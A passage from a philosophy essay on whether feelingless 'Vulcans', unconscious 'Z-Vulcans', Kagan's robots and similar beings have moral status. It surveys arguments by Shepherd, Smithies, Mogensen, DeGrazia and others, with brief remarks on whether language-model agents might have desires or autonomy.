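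This question has much more force for an injured octopus than for a Vulcan. If the octopus feels its injury, the injury hurts, and it's obvious why that matters. If the Vulcan experiences the failure of its experiment, it consciously thinks that the experiment failed, but the thought doesn't feel bad. Our confidence that conscious registration matters may therefore come mostly from cases in which registering something feels good or bad. This won't trouble someone who already thinks that conscious thought matters a great deal morally, but the registration proposal gives no independent reason to think so.

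### The Z-Vulcan objection

Motivational sentientism gives zombies no moral status, and Roelofs explains why we might be tempted to include them. We can ask a zombie what it cares about, get a sensible answer, and try to imagine its perspective. We may even want to help it. Roelofs says this empathy is possible but "by definition mistaken", because zombies claim to feel things they do not feel. If you empathize with a zombie that begs you to rescue its manuscript because losing it would break its heart, you are responding to heartbreak it would not feel.

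Shepherd replies that we can imagine zombies who make no such claims. A Z-Vulcan might tell you that it has spent eleven years cataloguing mosses, that botanists need the catalogue, and that it wants to finish. It asks you to consider its goals and plans, and says nothing about feelings. A Vulcan in the same position would have no feelings to report either. Shepherd finds no good reason why we should owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to the Z-Vulcan, and concludes that premise 3 of Roelofs's argument seems false.

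A Vulcan is conscious and would presumably say so. An exact functional copy without consciousness would say the same thing, so it would still be deluded about its own mind. To remove the delusion, we have to imagine a Z-Vulcan that denies having experiences or has no opinion on the subject. It then differs from the Vulcan in its beliefs about itself as well as in consciousness, but the difference in beliefs is minor and has no obvious bearing on whether you should let the Z-Vulcan finish the catalogue.

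Smithies also observes that if being disposed to pursue a goal is enough for desiring it, then zombies have desires in the same way as Vulcans. In that case, desires cannot explain why Vulcans matter without implying that zombies matter too. Shepherd takes this as a reason to think that zombies might matter, whereas Smithies looks for something more than motivation, which he thinks is pleasure.

Roelofs can answer that the false claims were only a symptom. Vulcans value things from within a conscious perspective, and a Z-Vulcan has no such perspective. Nothing seems attractive to it, and no action seems called for. It may describe its plans accurately, but if you try to imagine how the catalogue appears from its point of view, you are imagining something that doesn't exist. Even when a Z-Vulcan works hard, nothing motivates it in Roelofs's subjective sense of the word.

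This position is consistent, but it makes premise 3 true almost by definition and moves the dispute to premise 2, which now needs a reason why a being's interests must be able to motivate it in this conscious sense. Railton's thought was that you cannot be entirely indifferent to your own good. A passive perceiver is indifferent to everything it sees, but the Z-Vulcan plans its years around the mosses and protests when someone interferes. Roelofs would have to show that this kind of engagement is not enough, and Shepherd doubts that anyone has. When Chalmers remarked in *Reality+* that with a zombie there is arguably "no one home to mistreat", Shepherd replied that there is someone, because zombies have values, personalities and ambitions.

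The appeal to perspective also raises a question about empathy with Vulcans. Most people who sympathise with a Vulcan over its ruined catalogue will feel a pang on its behalf, but the Vulcan feels none. If empathy with zombies is mistaken because it attributes absent feelings, then much ordinary empathy with Vulcans is mistaken too. Roelofs could recommend a cooler kind of empathy, in which we imagine consciously judging that the catalogue is worth finishing. That would be accurate for the Vulcan but not for the Z-Vulcan. But the two have the same goals and reach the same judgments, so the only morally relevant difference between them would be what it is like to make a judgment. Roelofs would then need to provide the same explanation that Chalmers needs to provide, since Chalmers thinks that conscious thought gives Vulcans their status.

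Smithies considers a defence of Vulcans based on conscious value judgments and objects that such judgments cannot supply reasons of their own. If a Vulcan has no grounds for thinking that mosses are important, its judgment doesn't justify studying them. If it has grounds, those grounds justify studying mosses, and the judgment only transmits that justification. Chalmers answers that a similar argument would threaten every justified belief, including beliefs about mathematics, and that some beliefs about value may need no further support. Smithies also objects that the defence protects only conscious beings sophisticated enough to make value judgments. This is less of a problem for Roelofs than for someone who wants to include every conscious being, since feelings can motivate babies and animals that make no such judgments.

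On a bolder reply, Z-Vulcans have no goals or reasons. In earlier work that Shepherd discusses, Smithies argues that a mental state can play a role in reasoning only if its owner can introspect it, and that introspection requires consciousness. If that is right, a Z-Vulcan only resembles a reasoner. Shepherd objects that an unconscious system might have a capacity that does everything introspection does. He adds that humans seem to have unconscious beliefs and intentions that support inferences and adjust their actions rationally without introspection. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain that evidence and defend a disputed theory of thought before reaching the moral question.

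One could also hold that consciousness and agency matter only in combination. Shepherd finds this ad hoc, though Chalmers's suggestion that nothing can be meaningful to an unconscious being would make it less so. But that suggestion would change Roelofs's view. If consciousness is needed only so that goals can be meaningful to someone, the goals themselves could be unconscious. The Vulcan chemist who consciously sees and hears while unconscious goals guide her work would then matter, even though her conscious states don't motivate her.

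Birch's principle offers a compromise, because it allows the Z-Vulcan to have interests that count for less. He leaves open how much less. There might be a "consciousness multiplier". If it were 1,000, a Vulcan's interest in finishing its catalogue would outweigh the same interest in 999 Z-Vulcans but not in 1,001. Or conscious interests might take absolute priority, so that no number of Z-Vulcans could outweigh one Vulcan. Either option would preserve the judgment that Vulcans matter more. But Roelofs would have to give up premise 3 to adopt either, because the Z-Vulcan would then have morally significant interests, and so moral status, without being conscious.

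## The view that goals and reasoning matter even without consciousness

Someone who sees no good reason to help the Vulcan with its moss catalogue but ignore the Z-Vulcan may conclude that both matter, which is the agency view. Its defenders can agree that consciousness is valuable and that a capacity for pain gives a being moral status. They think people are right to want to protect Vulcans, but because of the Vulcans' goals and reasoning rather than their experience.

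Few philosophers hold the view, though several have moved towards it. In *The value of consciousness*, Neil Levy argues that philosophers have weaker grounds than they suppose for thinking that consciousness explains the value of our lives. He thinks that what our mental states do and represent can explain much of what matters to us.

### Kagan's robots

Shelly Kagan illustrates the view in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. He imagines that in the distant future we discover a planet of robots. Our best scientific theory of consciousness implies that they have none, but they make art, form friendships and raise families. You are a scientist who wants to know how they work. You capture a small one and, despite its protests, are about to cut it open when its mother runs up. She begs you not to kill it and angrily insists that you have no right to treat her child as a thing.

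Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to dissect the child. He says it "simply doesn't matter" to him that the robots lack sentience, because they are agents with plans and ambitions for their own lives.

Uriah Kriegel has the opposite reaction in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* (2022). In a passage that Shepherd quotes, he complains that Kagan has slipped words for experiences into the story, such as "desperately", "angry" and "emotional". He says these words lead readers to automatically credit the robots with the experiences that such behaviour would indicate in a conscious being. Kriegel thinks you would have to be seriously confused to believe that you could harm "a collection of metal plates" by rearranging it.

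Kriegel suspects that Kagan's readers think the robots matter because of their goals, when they are really responding to feelings they imagine the robots have. Critics of the Vulcan case also suspect confounding, in which readers respond to the Vulcan's goals but attribute its moral importance to its consciousness.

We can try to remove the confound by rewriting the story so that the mother still has plans but no despair or anger. Suppose she calmly tells you that the small robot is learning to grind lenses, that she has arranged her next few years around teaching it, and that neither of them consents to the dissection. Many readers will probably be less horrified, and some will still think you should put down the saw. Even in this version, the words "mother" and "learning" may suggest an inner life. But Kriegel's wording is slanted too. It would be accurate to call a hospital patient a collection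 of cells, but that description would make her interests easy to overlook.

Kriegel also admits that his side must explain the intuition that nothing can go well or badly for a zombie. He finds this intuition compelling, but he sees considerable drawbacks in all five explanations he considers, and in rejecting the intuition.

Andreas Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, accepts Kagan's verdict but not his explanation. Kagan defines an agent as a being whose behaviour is guided by preferences about itself, and a preference as a disposition to act in ways that tend, according to one's beliefs, to bring something about. Corporations seem to be agents in this sense, yet breaking up a corporation doesn't horrify anyone the way breaking up the small robot does. Mogensen takes the difference to be that the robots have emotions. Kriegel also attributes readers' reactions to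 the emotional words in the story, but he concludes that readers are imagining experiences that don't exist, whereas Mogensen suggests that emotions might matter even if nobody feels them. Mogensen puts little weight on the case, because it is hard to picture a being that pleads desperately and has no experience.

### Phenumb's missing feelings

Unlike Kagan's robots, which have no experiences but seem full of emotion, Phenumb is conscious but lacks certain feelings. Carruthers introduced Phenumb in *Sympathy and subjectivity* in 1999. At the time, he believed that a mental state is conscious only if its owner can have thoughts about it, and that few animals can have thoughts about their own minds, so most animals have no conscious states. He had once tentatively concluded that sympathy for them was therefore inappropriate, but in this paper he tried to show that it might be appropriate.

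Carruthers begins by arguing that pain is bad for us because we don't want it. People on certain kinds of morphine report that their pain feels the same but no longer bothers them, and Carruthers thinks nothing bad is happening to them. He proposes that the most basic psychological harm is the frustration of a desire, but adds that the frustration must register in the being's own mind. He gives the example of a woman who has left Earth forever on a rocket with no radio. Lightning destroys the statue she commissioned in honour of her late husband. She will never find out, so Carruthers thinks she has not been harmed.

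This leaves open whether she would have to feel disappointed or only believe that the statue was gone. Carruthers uses Phenumb to answer this. Phenumb feels no satisfaction when he achieves a goal and no regret when he fails. But when he fails, he still believes that the goal was worth pursuing and that something he values has not come about.

Phenumb lacks "just the phenomenal feelings associated with the satisfaction and frustration of desire". His desires are conscious, his sight and hearing can be as rich as ours, and his pains can have felt qualities. In a footnote, Carruthers says that science fiction fans might identify Phenumb with Mr Spock or, better, a pure-blooded Vulcan, but he may not be a Vulcan in the philosophical sense. If pain always feels bad, Phenumb has affect. He is a philosophical Vulcan only if his pains, like those of the morphine patients, don't feel bad and he has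 no other good or bad feelings, and Carruthers stipulates neither condition.

Carruthers finds it obvious that Phenumb deserves moral concern. When Phenumb struggles towards a goal and fails, we can sympathise with him over the failure itself, since he has no feelings about it. If he asks for help with a project he cannot finish alone, we have some reason to help, even though finishing it will give him no satisfaction.

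This supports the judgment that Vulcans matter, but not yet the agency view, because Phenumb is conscious. Carruthers therefore asks whether it makes a difference that Phenumb's desires are conscious. He finds that Phenumb differs from an animal with unconscious desires in two ways: he knows what he desires, and he has preferences about his desires. The knowledge seems irrelevant, because it is the desire that goes unsatisfied, not his belief that he has it. To show that the preferences are irrelevant too, Carruthers describes Mary, who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving to go unsatisfied because she is trying to give up smoking. We can sympathise with her over the craving even though she is getting her wish. Carruthers concludes that we can appropriately sympathise with an animal that has a desire and believes it is unfulfilled, even if the animal has no conscious states.

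This argument depends on his theory of consciousness. If a state is conscious because its owner can think about it, then Phenumb's thoughts about his desires may be all that separates him from the animal. But if experience is something more, they also differ because there is something it is like to be Phenumb. The example of Mary doesn't remove this difference, because she is conscious and her craving presumably feels unpleasant.

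Carruthers's conclusion is also weaker than the agency view. He argues that sympathy for unconscious frustration can be appropriate, but leaves open whether morality requires it. He says consciousness may be necessary for full moral personhood.

The paper also offers an explanation of why people resist the agency view. Imagining a mental state from the inside means imagining what it is like, so we fail when we try to imagine an unconscious disappointment this way. Carruthers thinks we mistake this limit of our imagination for a fact about what deserves sympathy. If he is right, the thought that there is "no one home" in a zombie may be as unreliable as Kriegel thinks our pity for the robot child is.

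### A dilemma about agency

Shepherd argues that people who accept the Vulcan verdict are under pressure to accept the agency view as well. He is addressing consciousness sentientists who explain the Vulcan's moral status partly by its agency. They have to deny that Z-Vulcans matter, either by saying that agency requires consciousness, so that a Z-Vulcan is not an agent, or by saying that a Z-Vulcan is an agent but agency counts only when combined with consciousness. Shepherd thinks the first claim is hard to defend for anyone who finds zombies conceivable, since zombies seem to plan and act intentionally as much as we do, and he finds the second ad hoc.

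Mogensen (2025) makes the second option clearer in *Once More, Without Feeling*. Consciousness might be an enabling condition, something that must hold before another fact can count as a reason. For example, a train ticket entitles you to a seat only if the train is running, but your entitlement comes from the ticket. Similarly, a Vulcan's goals might give us reasons not to interfere with it, but only because it is conscious.

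Mogensen's main worry is that this looks like prejudice. If you burn a Vulcan's catalogue and a Z-Vulcan's catalogue, you wreck the same sort of project in the same way, yet on this view only the first act wrongs anyone. The worry is serious but not decisive. Treating two beings differently is prejudiced only if the difference between them is irrelevant, and the two sides disagree about whether consciousness is relevant. A defender of the enabling condition still needs to explain why consciousness should have this role.

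*Animals and the agency account of moral status* (2020) defends the first option. It holds that a being has moral status if and only if it is capable of intentional action, but that any being with the capacities needed for agency is also sentient. If so, zombies have no moral status, because without consciousness they cannot be agents.

### Can an unconscious being reason?

Smithies's argument that a Z-Vulcan only resembles a reasoner comes from his 2012 paper *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, which defends the stronger claim that zombies have no thoughts at all. He links reasoning to introspection, and so to consciousness, through critical reflection. A belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive ideal critical reflection, and you can reflect critically only on what you can introspect. A zombie's inner states would therefore control its behavior without being reasons for anything.

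Shepherd's first reply is that an unconscious system might have something that works just like introspection. This relies on his view that we should call a capacity by the same name as a human one if it functions as our best science says the human one does and explains the same behaviour. When a Z-Vulcan reports that it believes its moss samples are mislabelled, checks why it believes this and changes its mind, something in it is doing what introspection does in us. Smithies can respond that this only imitates introspection, but then he needs an independent reason to think that the imitation cannot support reasoning.

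His second reply is that people's unconscious beliefs can support inferences without introspection. This is a problem for the claim that every reason must be open to introspection, but it is weaker evidence that a zombie could reason, because these people are conscious. Their unconscious inferences might be rational only because they belong to someone who can reflect on other things.

Mogensen gives a different argument for connecting reasoning to consciousness. When you look out at a garden covered in snow, you are justified in believing that it has snowed, and part of the justification seems to be what it is like to see the snow. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when prompted they can guess reliably whether an object is there. Mogensen thinks they are not justified in believing that the object is there. A Z-Vulcan would have no visual experience,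 so even its accurate beliefs about its mosses might be no better justified than these guesses.

But people with blindsight lack more than visual experience. They also have to be prompted, and they don't think they know the answer. A Z-Vulcan sorts its samples without prompting, notices when one is out of place and checks doubtful cases under a lens. If a patient with blindsight did all this as easily as a sighted person, we might be less sure that the patient's beliefs were unjustified. Some philosophers also hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, in which case Z-Vulcans could have many justified beliefs. Mogensen replies that these philosophers may be describing what makes a belief justified, whereas autonomy depends on whether the person is justified in holding it.

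MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* summarises a paper in which Jen Semler argues that a being could act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without being conscious. She is writing about what a being can do as a moral agent, not whether others owe it anything. But if she is right, unconscious beings can have some of the most sophisticated capacities that make Vulcans impressive.

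### Knowing what is valuable

Shepherd also gives a positive argument that Z-Vulcans matter. It builds on his point that acquaintance is not the only kind of contact with value, since a zombie could learn what is valuable through testimony, inference or imagination. He finds it compelling that a psychologically sophisticated being that knows what is valuable, and makes plans based on that knowledge, "deserves the chance" to carry them out. Anyone who wants to exclude zombies has to show that acquaintance makes a moral difference that other kinds of knowledge do not.

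The conclusion is only about moral status. Shepherd says it is compatible with zombies having no welfare and no mental states that are valuable in themselves. He says he is very tempted by the conclusion, and he ends the paper by treating affective sentientism, consciousness sentientism and the agency view as views that reasonable people can hold.

The argument combines knowing what is valuable with planning around it, and the planning seems to provide most of the support. An unconscious system could know which paintings are beautiful and which lives are admirable, answer questions about them accurately, and want nothing. It is hard to say what such a system would deserve a chance to do. If it also had a plan to restore a damaged fresco, there would at least be something we could prevent it from doing. Shepherd himself later says that sophisticated agency may be the better explanation.

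One of his examples is also open to Kriegel's complaint. When asked what it is doing, his zombie answers that it is "enjoying the sunset". A reader who imagines a being enjoying a sunset may well be imagining a feeling.

### Desire, autonomy or agency

Defenders of the agency view need to decide which part of a Vulcan's mental life makes it matter morally. Mogensen's 2024 paper examines desire. The simplest argument, which he finds in Kagan and in the philosopher Gwen Bradford, begins with the popular theory that a being's life goes better when its desires are fulfilled. You want many things you aren't thinking about right now, so desires apparently need not be conscious. If a being with no consciousness at all can have desires, things can go well or badly for it.

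Mogensen thinks this argument proves too much. Many philosophers hold that corporations literally have beliefs and desires, but, as he puts it, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." He therefore claims that a desire contributes to welfare only if it involves some positive emotion towards its object, or a disposition to have one. He supports this restriction independently by arguing that it explains why you seem to give something up when you decline the last slice of a delicious pizza out of politeness, even though you do what you are most motivated to do. The restriction changes which beings the argument covers, but the theory of desire behind it is controversial.

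Mogensen also argues that emotions may occur without consciousness. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they affected how much thirsty people poured and drank. Mogensen concedes that such faint reactions make little or no obvious difference to anyone's welfare. He also mentions fruit flies, which may or may not be conscious. When a stimulus repeatedly imitates a predator passing overhead, the flies move and hop more and take tens of seconds to settle down afterwards. If this is unconscious fear, the flies could have welfare on his theory.

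Mogensen is fairly confident that desire needs something like positive emotion for its fulfilment to be good for anyone. He has only modest confidence that unconscious emotion would be enough. His position is unusual in this debate, since it suggests that an unconscious robot with real emotions could have welfare, while a Vulcan with no emotion could gain nothing from having its desires fulfilled.

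Mogensen does not infer that we may kill Vulcans for trivial reasons. In a 2025 paper, he argues that autonomy can give a being moral status even if nothing is good or bad for it. He describes an agent called Artemis, who directs her behaviour by rational reflection. She makes reasonably accurate judgments about what is worth doing, knows enough about her situation, and did not get her values through manipulation. None of this requires emotion. Mogensen thinks welfare does, so Artemis may have no welfare.

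Mogensen argues that Artemis could still be wronged, because some duties do not depend on anyone's welfare. Suppose your housemate is vegan on moral grounds, and you secretly add a little meat to her lentil stew because you think she needs the protein. Even if she never finds out and her health improves, you wrong her by overriding her authority over her own life. Artemis has such authority too. Mogensen also thinks that killing a happy person and killing a depressed person are about equally wrong, which suggests that the wrongness comes mainly from the victim's autonomy. This would explain why killing Vulcans to give a hamster a huckleberry seems wrong.

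On this account, we would owe Vulcans respect, but perhaps not much help. For example, it would be wrong to smash the astronomer's telescope, but we may have no duty to buy her a new one. Mogensen observes that a person who needs money for food has a claim on us that he would not have if he wanted the money for his church, even if he cared more about the church. If Vulcans have no welfare, all their requests may be like the request for the church.

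Autonomy supports the agency view only if a being can be autonomous without being conscious, and Mogensen doubts this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was inclined to think that autonomy requires consciousness, for the reason given above about perception and justified belief, though he regards the question as open. If autonomy does require consciousness, he can explain the Vulcan's status by its autonomy and still deny that a Z-Vulcan has the same claim to respect.

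Nicolas Delon, in *Agential value*, the summary of a paper for a 2023 symposium, defends the broader view that agency alone is enough for both welfare and moral status. In his view, events can be good or bad for an agent because they promote or frustrate its aims, or because they involve exercising its agency, as planning, exploring and playing do. He uses the Vulcan to make it plausible that a being's life could go well or badly without sentience. But Vulcans lack only affect, which is sentience in the narrow sense, so Delon needs a case like Kagan's robots or the Z-Vulcan to show that consciousness is unnecessary too.

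### A simple goal-seeking machine

The three proposals imply different conclusions about a machine that has goals but little else. Imagine a hospital delivery robot that plans a route to the pharmacy, finds another way when a trolley blocks the corridor, and returns to its charger before its battery runs out. Assume it has no consciousness, emotion or ability to ask whether its deliveries are worthwhile.

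| Does it have moral status on this basis? | Desire with positive emotion | Autonomy | Goal-directed agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan with no emotion of any kind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kagan's robot child | Yes, if its unconscious emotions are real | Only if it can govern itself by reasons, which may require consciousness | Yes |
| Delivery robot | No | No | Depends on what counts as agency |

Kagan's definition of agency comes close to including the delivery robot. The robot is disposed to keep itself charged, and if its map counts as a set of beliefs, it acts on them. It may also meet Carruthers's condition for frustration, since when the corridor is blocked, it represents both the delivery it is trying to make and the fact that it has not yet succeeded. But most people would not feel they had wronged the machine by leaving a trolley in its way. A defender of the agency view could reply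 that the machine has no genuine beliefs or desires, that its interests count for very little, or that agency must be more sophisticated than this. The last reply brings the view closer to Mogensen's account of autonomy.

Delon says that cars and computers lack moral status, so he presumably wants to exclude most simple machines. But his examples of exercising agency include planning and exploring, and the delivery robot at least plans. His summary does not define agency, and a commenter asked him what it consists in and whether groups can have it. A low threshold for agency would include delivery robots and perhaps corporations, while a high one may exclude some of the animals whose agency he wants to recognise.

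Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, set a much higher threshold for agency. They argue that even the sophisticated AI systems of the time lacked genuine agency, because they worked strictly within objectives that people had programmed into them. By this standard, the delivery robot is clearly not an agent. But the origin of a goal cannot be the whole explanation, since animals do not choose to get thirsty either.

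Delon holds that AI systems could have moral status without sentience, so we could not settle their status just by finding out whether they are conscious. Mogensen said in the 80,000 Hours interview that certain agents built on language models plausibly have desires, if a desire is only a disposition to act, but he thought it much less plausible that they have desires involving emotion. Many theories tie emotion to monitoring one's own body, and most language models have no body. But in the 2024 paper he worries that these theories may describe only how emotion works in animals.

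He saw some progress toward autonomy in AI systems. Reasoning models can review earlier steps in their reasoning, and researchers at Anthropic have reported that language models have a limited and unreliable ability to introspect. He was unsure whether training values into a model is the kind of manipulation that destroys autonomy, since parents also shape their children's values. If autonomy requires consciousness, as he suspects, a system that reflected well on its goals might still lack the autonomy that demands respect.

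## The view that nothing matters to a being without feelings

Affective sentientists deny that Vulcans have moral status, so they have to explain why many people judge otherwise. In a 2021 chapter that Shepherd quotes, David DeGrazia addresses this problem by imagining conscious angels who have no feelings and who aim to do certain things simply because they are right. He thinks that a being with no emotional concern for its own aims has nothing "at stake", so he rejects the suggestion that the angels still have an interest in noninterference and therefore have moral status.

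The angels have no careers or families, so readers have fewer features of ordinary human life to respond to than in the usual Vulcan case. Shepherd is still torn. He finds DeGrazia's answer somewhat compelling, and can think of the angels as like a supercomputer that solves hard moral problems and that we could turn off without worrying. But the longer he considers angels and Vulcans, the less sure he is that moral status requires feeling.

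### Emotional indifference and vulnerability

In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) returns to the angels and credits the challenge to the philosopher Frances Kamm. He holds that a being has moral status only if it has interests and we have obligations that respond to them, and that only sentient beings have interests. By "sentient" he means able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, which include satisfaction, frustration and any form of caring.

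DeGrazia then argues that if the angels care about their aims, they will tend to feel frustrated when someone thwarts them, so they have feelings. If they feel nothing, he says, they are "entirely invulnerable", and a being that nothing can hurt has no interests. He suggests that much of the point of ascribing moral status is to recognise that certain beings are vulnerable. A perfect and omnipotent God would deserve reverence but would not have moral status, just as someone without a body would not need clothes.

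The comparison with God doesn't quite fit the angels. Nobody can stop an omnipotent being from doing anything, but someone could lock an angel in a cellar on the day it had promised to testify for an innocent prisoner. The angel wouldn't be upset, but it would fail to do what it thought was right. The two sides disagree about whether this makes the angel vulnerable in a morally important way.

The dilemma also depends on treating care as a feeling. Chalmers allows that someone could define the word that way, but says Vulcans still value things, since they judge some things important and live accordingly. To answer him, DeGrazia would need to show that valuing something without feeling is not enough for it to matter to the being who values it.

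DeGrazia holds his view tentatively and offers an amendment for readers who aren't persuaded. On the amended view, a being has interests and moral status if it is conscious and has either feelings or values. This includes angels and Vulcans but excludes Z-Vulcans and passive perceivers. A reader who thinks the angels matter could therefore give up affective sentientism without concluding that every conscious being matters.

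The angels' values seem to affect our reactions. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, describes a conscious robot that perceives, thinks, remembers and carries out its built-in aims. It doesn't care whether it achieves them or whether it is destroyed. He thinks we might admire this robot as we admire a rainbow or a painting, but could not sympathise with it. Many readers will probably accept this more easily than his verdict on the angels, who act as they do because they think it is right. Neither the robot nor the angels have feelings, so anyone who judges them differently is responding to something other than feelings.

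### Three mistakes in imagining Vulcans

Smithies thinks the Vulcan verdict can seem more plausible than it is when people imagine a being that still has some feelings, and he gives three warnings against this mistake.

A being without feelings lacks intellectual pleasure as well as bodily pleasure. According to Smithies, feeling pleasure always means being pleased about something, and bodily pleasure is the special case of being pleased about a sensation or what it represents. The anaesthetised motorcyclist who is glad to be alive shows that pleasure can remain when sensation is gone. A Vulcan mathematician therefore cannot enjoy an elegant proof or be pleased to have finished it.

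The second warning is against imagining a Vulcan with felt desires or emotions. A Vulcan can consciously judge that something is good, but it cannot long for it or dread losing it. Smithies thinks such feelings are themselves pleasant or unpleasant. When you feel a desire for something, you feel pleasure at the thought of having it or displeasure at the thought of not having it.

In another version of the paper, *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies leaves this question open. He notes that hunger and unrequited love can feel unpleasant even though they present the food or the beloved in a positive light. In the version that defends hedonic sentientism, he replies that unrequited love is bittersweet, because it is pleasant to imagine that your love is returned and unpleasant to know that it isn't. Vulcans lack these feelings on either account.

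The third warning, the one about Mr Spock, is against imagining faint feelings in place of none. A reader who pictures a very reserved person is probably picturing someone who feels a little.

Suppose a Vulcan engineer learns that a flood has destroyed the bridge she spent ten years designing. She isn't heartbroken, she doesn't long to see it rebuilt, and she doesn't feel even a small, hidden pang of regret. She judges that the town still needs a bridge and starts a new set of drawings. If you felt sorry for her when you read about the flood, you may no longer feel that way.

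These warnings are useful, but Smithies says he still feels the force of the intuition after giving them, so he needs another reason to distrust it.

Near the end of his paper, Smithies suggests that people may be confusing human-like Vulcans with the humans they "superficially resemble". But zombies resemble humans too, and he shares Chalmers's judgment that you should sacrifice five zombies to save one human. We need to know why a human appearance would mislead us more about Vulcans than about zombies.

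He could answer that zombies are easier to imagine correctly, because we only have to remove a being's whole inner life. To imagine a being that sees and thinks but doesn't feel, we have to keep most of its inner life and take out every feeling, and we may miss some.

In a discussion he calls highly speculative, DeGrazia guesses that conscious creatures survive better if they care about their aims, so bees probably have feelings if they are conscious. If he is right, nearly every conscious creature we have seen pursuing a goal also cared about it, and we may assume out of habit that a Vulcan does too. This would explain how people could wrongly judge that Vulcans matter. It isn't evidence that the judgment is wrong, since people could have the same habit even if Vulcans did matter.

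### Moral status and moral significance

Smithies also argues that we can accept much of what Chalmers says about killing Vulcans without granting them moral status. Something has moral significance if it matters to what we should do, but it has moral status only if it matters for its own sake. It would be monstrous to destroy a beautiful rainforest or a valuable artwork for your own convenience, yet Smithies thinks that neither has moral status, because nothing can be good or bad for them. They matter morally because of their effects on beings for whom things can be good or bad. He thinks killing a Vulcan to save an hour's travel could be wrong for the same reason.

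Smithies uses the distinction to explain why Chalmers hesitates to sacrifice a planet of zombies to save one chicken. If conscious beings value the zombies highly enough, it may be permissible to let the chicken die to preserve them. Chalmers told readers to set aside the zombies' usefulness to others, but Smithies could reply that this is hard to do.

Chalmers replies that he judges Vulcans to matter about as much as humans and in much the same way, which is a stronger claim than that killing one would be wrong. He also thinks killing a Vulcan would still be just about as bad if we stipulate that its death has no consequences for any other being with moral status.

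If we accept the stipulation, the Vulcan's death has no effects on others that could make it bad. The comparison with a human also distinguishes Vulcans from artworks, since few people would hesitate to burn a great painting to save a stranger's life.

Smithies also accepts that some things are valuable in themselves even if they are good for nobody, and he allows that a Vulcan's life may be one of them. Destroying that life could then be bad even if it affected no one else, as it might be bad to destroy a beautiful valley that nobody will ever see. But this reply doesn't explain why killing a Vulcan seems about as bad as killing a human, or why it seems to wrong the Vulcan.

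Smithies is therefore right that the case about saving an hour does not establish moral status. Chalmers's more specific judgment does support moral status, at least for people who share that judgment after taking the stipulation seriously. But the judgment doesn't remove the confound, because a Vulcan, unlike a painting, can object and has plans that its death would cut short.

### The demand for an explanation

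Smithies doesn't want the debate to end in a clash of intuitions, so he asks what could explain two claims that Chalmers defended in *Reality+*:

- Every conscious being is a welfare subject.
- No unconscious being is a welfare subject.

He reconstructs Chalmers's explanation as the view that all consciousness is valuable in itself and that the value of everything else depends on the value of consciousness. Every conscious being therefore has something good that it could lose, but nothing can be good for a zombie.

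Smithies objects that this treats two kinds of value as one. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable in itself, apart from what it leads to. It has welfare value if it is good for someone. Many philosophers think that knowledge has intrinsic value, but learning how many bricks are in a wall doesn't seem to improve your life unless you are curious about it.

Smithies also uses a thought experiment from G. E. Moore, who compared two worlds that nobody can ever see, one of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a single heap of filth. Moore thought the beautiful world was better, and Smithies agrees, although it isn't better for anyone. It therefore seems false that all value depends on consciousness.

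Chalmers can restrict his claim to what is good or bad for someone, and Smithies accepts that this kind of value requires consciousness. But then Chalmers has to show that consciousness is good for every conscious being, not just that it is valuable in itself.

Smithies borrows a case from Andrew Lee to further separate the two kinds of value. One world contains a single creature whose only experience is pain, and another contains a single creature with no consciousness. Smithies finds it awesome that consciousness exists in the first world, but he thinks the creature there would be better off without it.

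Chalmers could reply that consciousness is always good for a being but that pain can outweigh it. Suppose being conscious adds 5 units of welfare and the creature's pain reduces its welfare by *p* units. Its total welfare is 5 − *p*, which is positive whenever *p* is less than 5. Smithies finds it implausible that a life of nothing but mild pain could be good overall for the creature. Chalmers could make the result less strange by giving such simple consciousness a much smaller value, but the simplest conscious beings would then have very little to lose.

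Most of us seem to value our own consciousness. Charles Siewert observes that many people would refuse an operation that removed all their experience but left their behaviour unchanged. Smithies answers that we value particular experiences, such as the pleasures of drinking wine or thinking about philosophy. He would not prefer a future in which he experienced only a monotonous tune stuck in his head over a permanent coma.

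Someone might agree about the tune but still prefer decades of unemotional mathematics to a coma. Smithies can say that this future would be good for her because it would satisfy a desire she has now. It doesn't follow that it would be good for a being that had always been indifferent to mathematics. But a Vulcan may judge mathematics to be important, and whether it still counts as indifferent depends on whether such a judgment requires a feeling.

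Chalmers later proposed that consciousness enables other things to be good for a being. The objections about intrinsic value have less force against this proposal, because it doesn't require consciousness itself to be good for every being that has it.

Smithies's own explanation combines the resonance constraint with the claim that desires give us reasons to act only by disposing us to feel pleasure. He defends this claim with Warren Quinn's example of a man who has a pointless urge to turn on radios. If Smithies is right, zombies have no welfare because they feel nothing at all, and Vulcans have none because they feel no pleasure or displeasure.

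Affective sentientists can easily explain why some experiences matter. Shepherd says that good and bad experiences "wear their value on their sleeve", since the badness of a pain is part of what it is like to have it. But this doesn't explain why a being that cannot have such experiences can't benefit from anything else. Smithies has to explain this because he accepts, because of the experience machine, that welfare depends on more than experience. He therefore makes the capacity for feeling a condition for benefiting from other things, much as Chalmers makes consciousness a condition. Unlike Chalmers, he has a reason for his condition, which is that nothing can be good for a being that is indifferent to everything.

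The demand for an explanation is a problem only for people who deny that zombies can have welfare. Smithies notes that Gwen Bradford rejects this denial because she thinks nobody has explained it in a principled and plausible way. A defender of the agency view could accept Smithies's criticisms of Chalmers and conclude that both Vulcans and Z-Vulcans matter.

Smithies says that anyone who rejects his link between moral status and welfare can treat the debate as one about welfare. If Mogensen is right that we can wrong an autonomous being that has no welfare, killing the Vulcan could be seriously wrong even if Smithies is right about its welfare.

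### A lack of feeling as a loss

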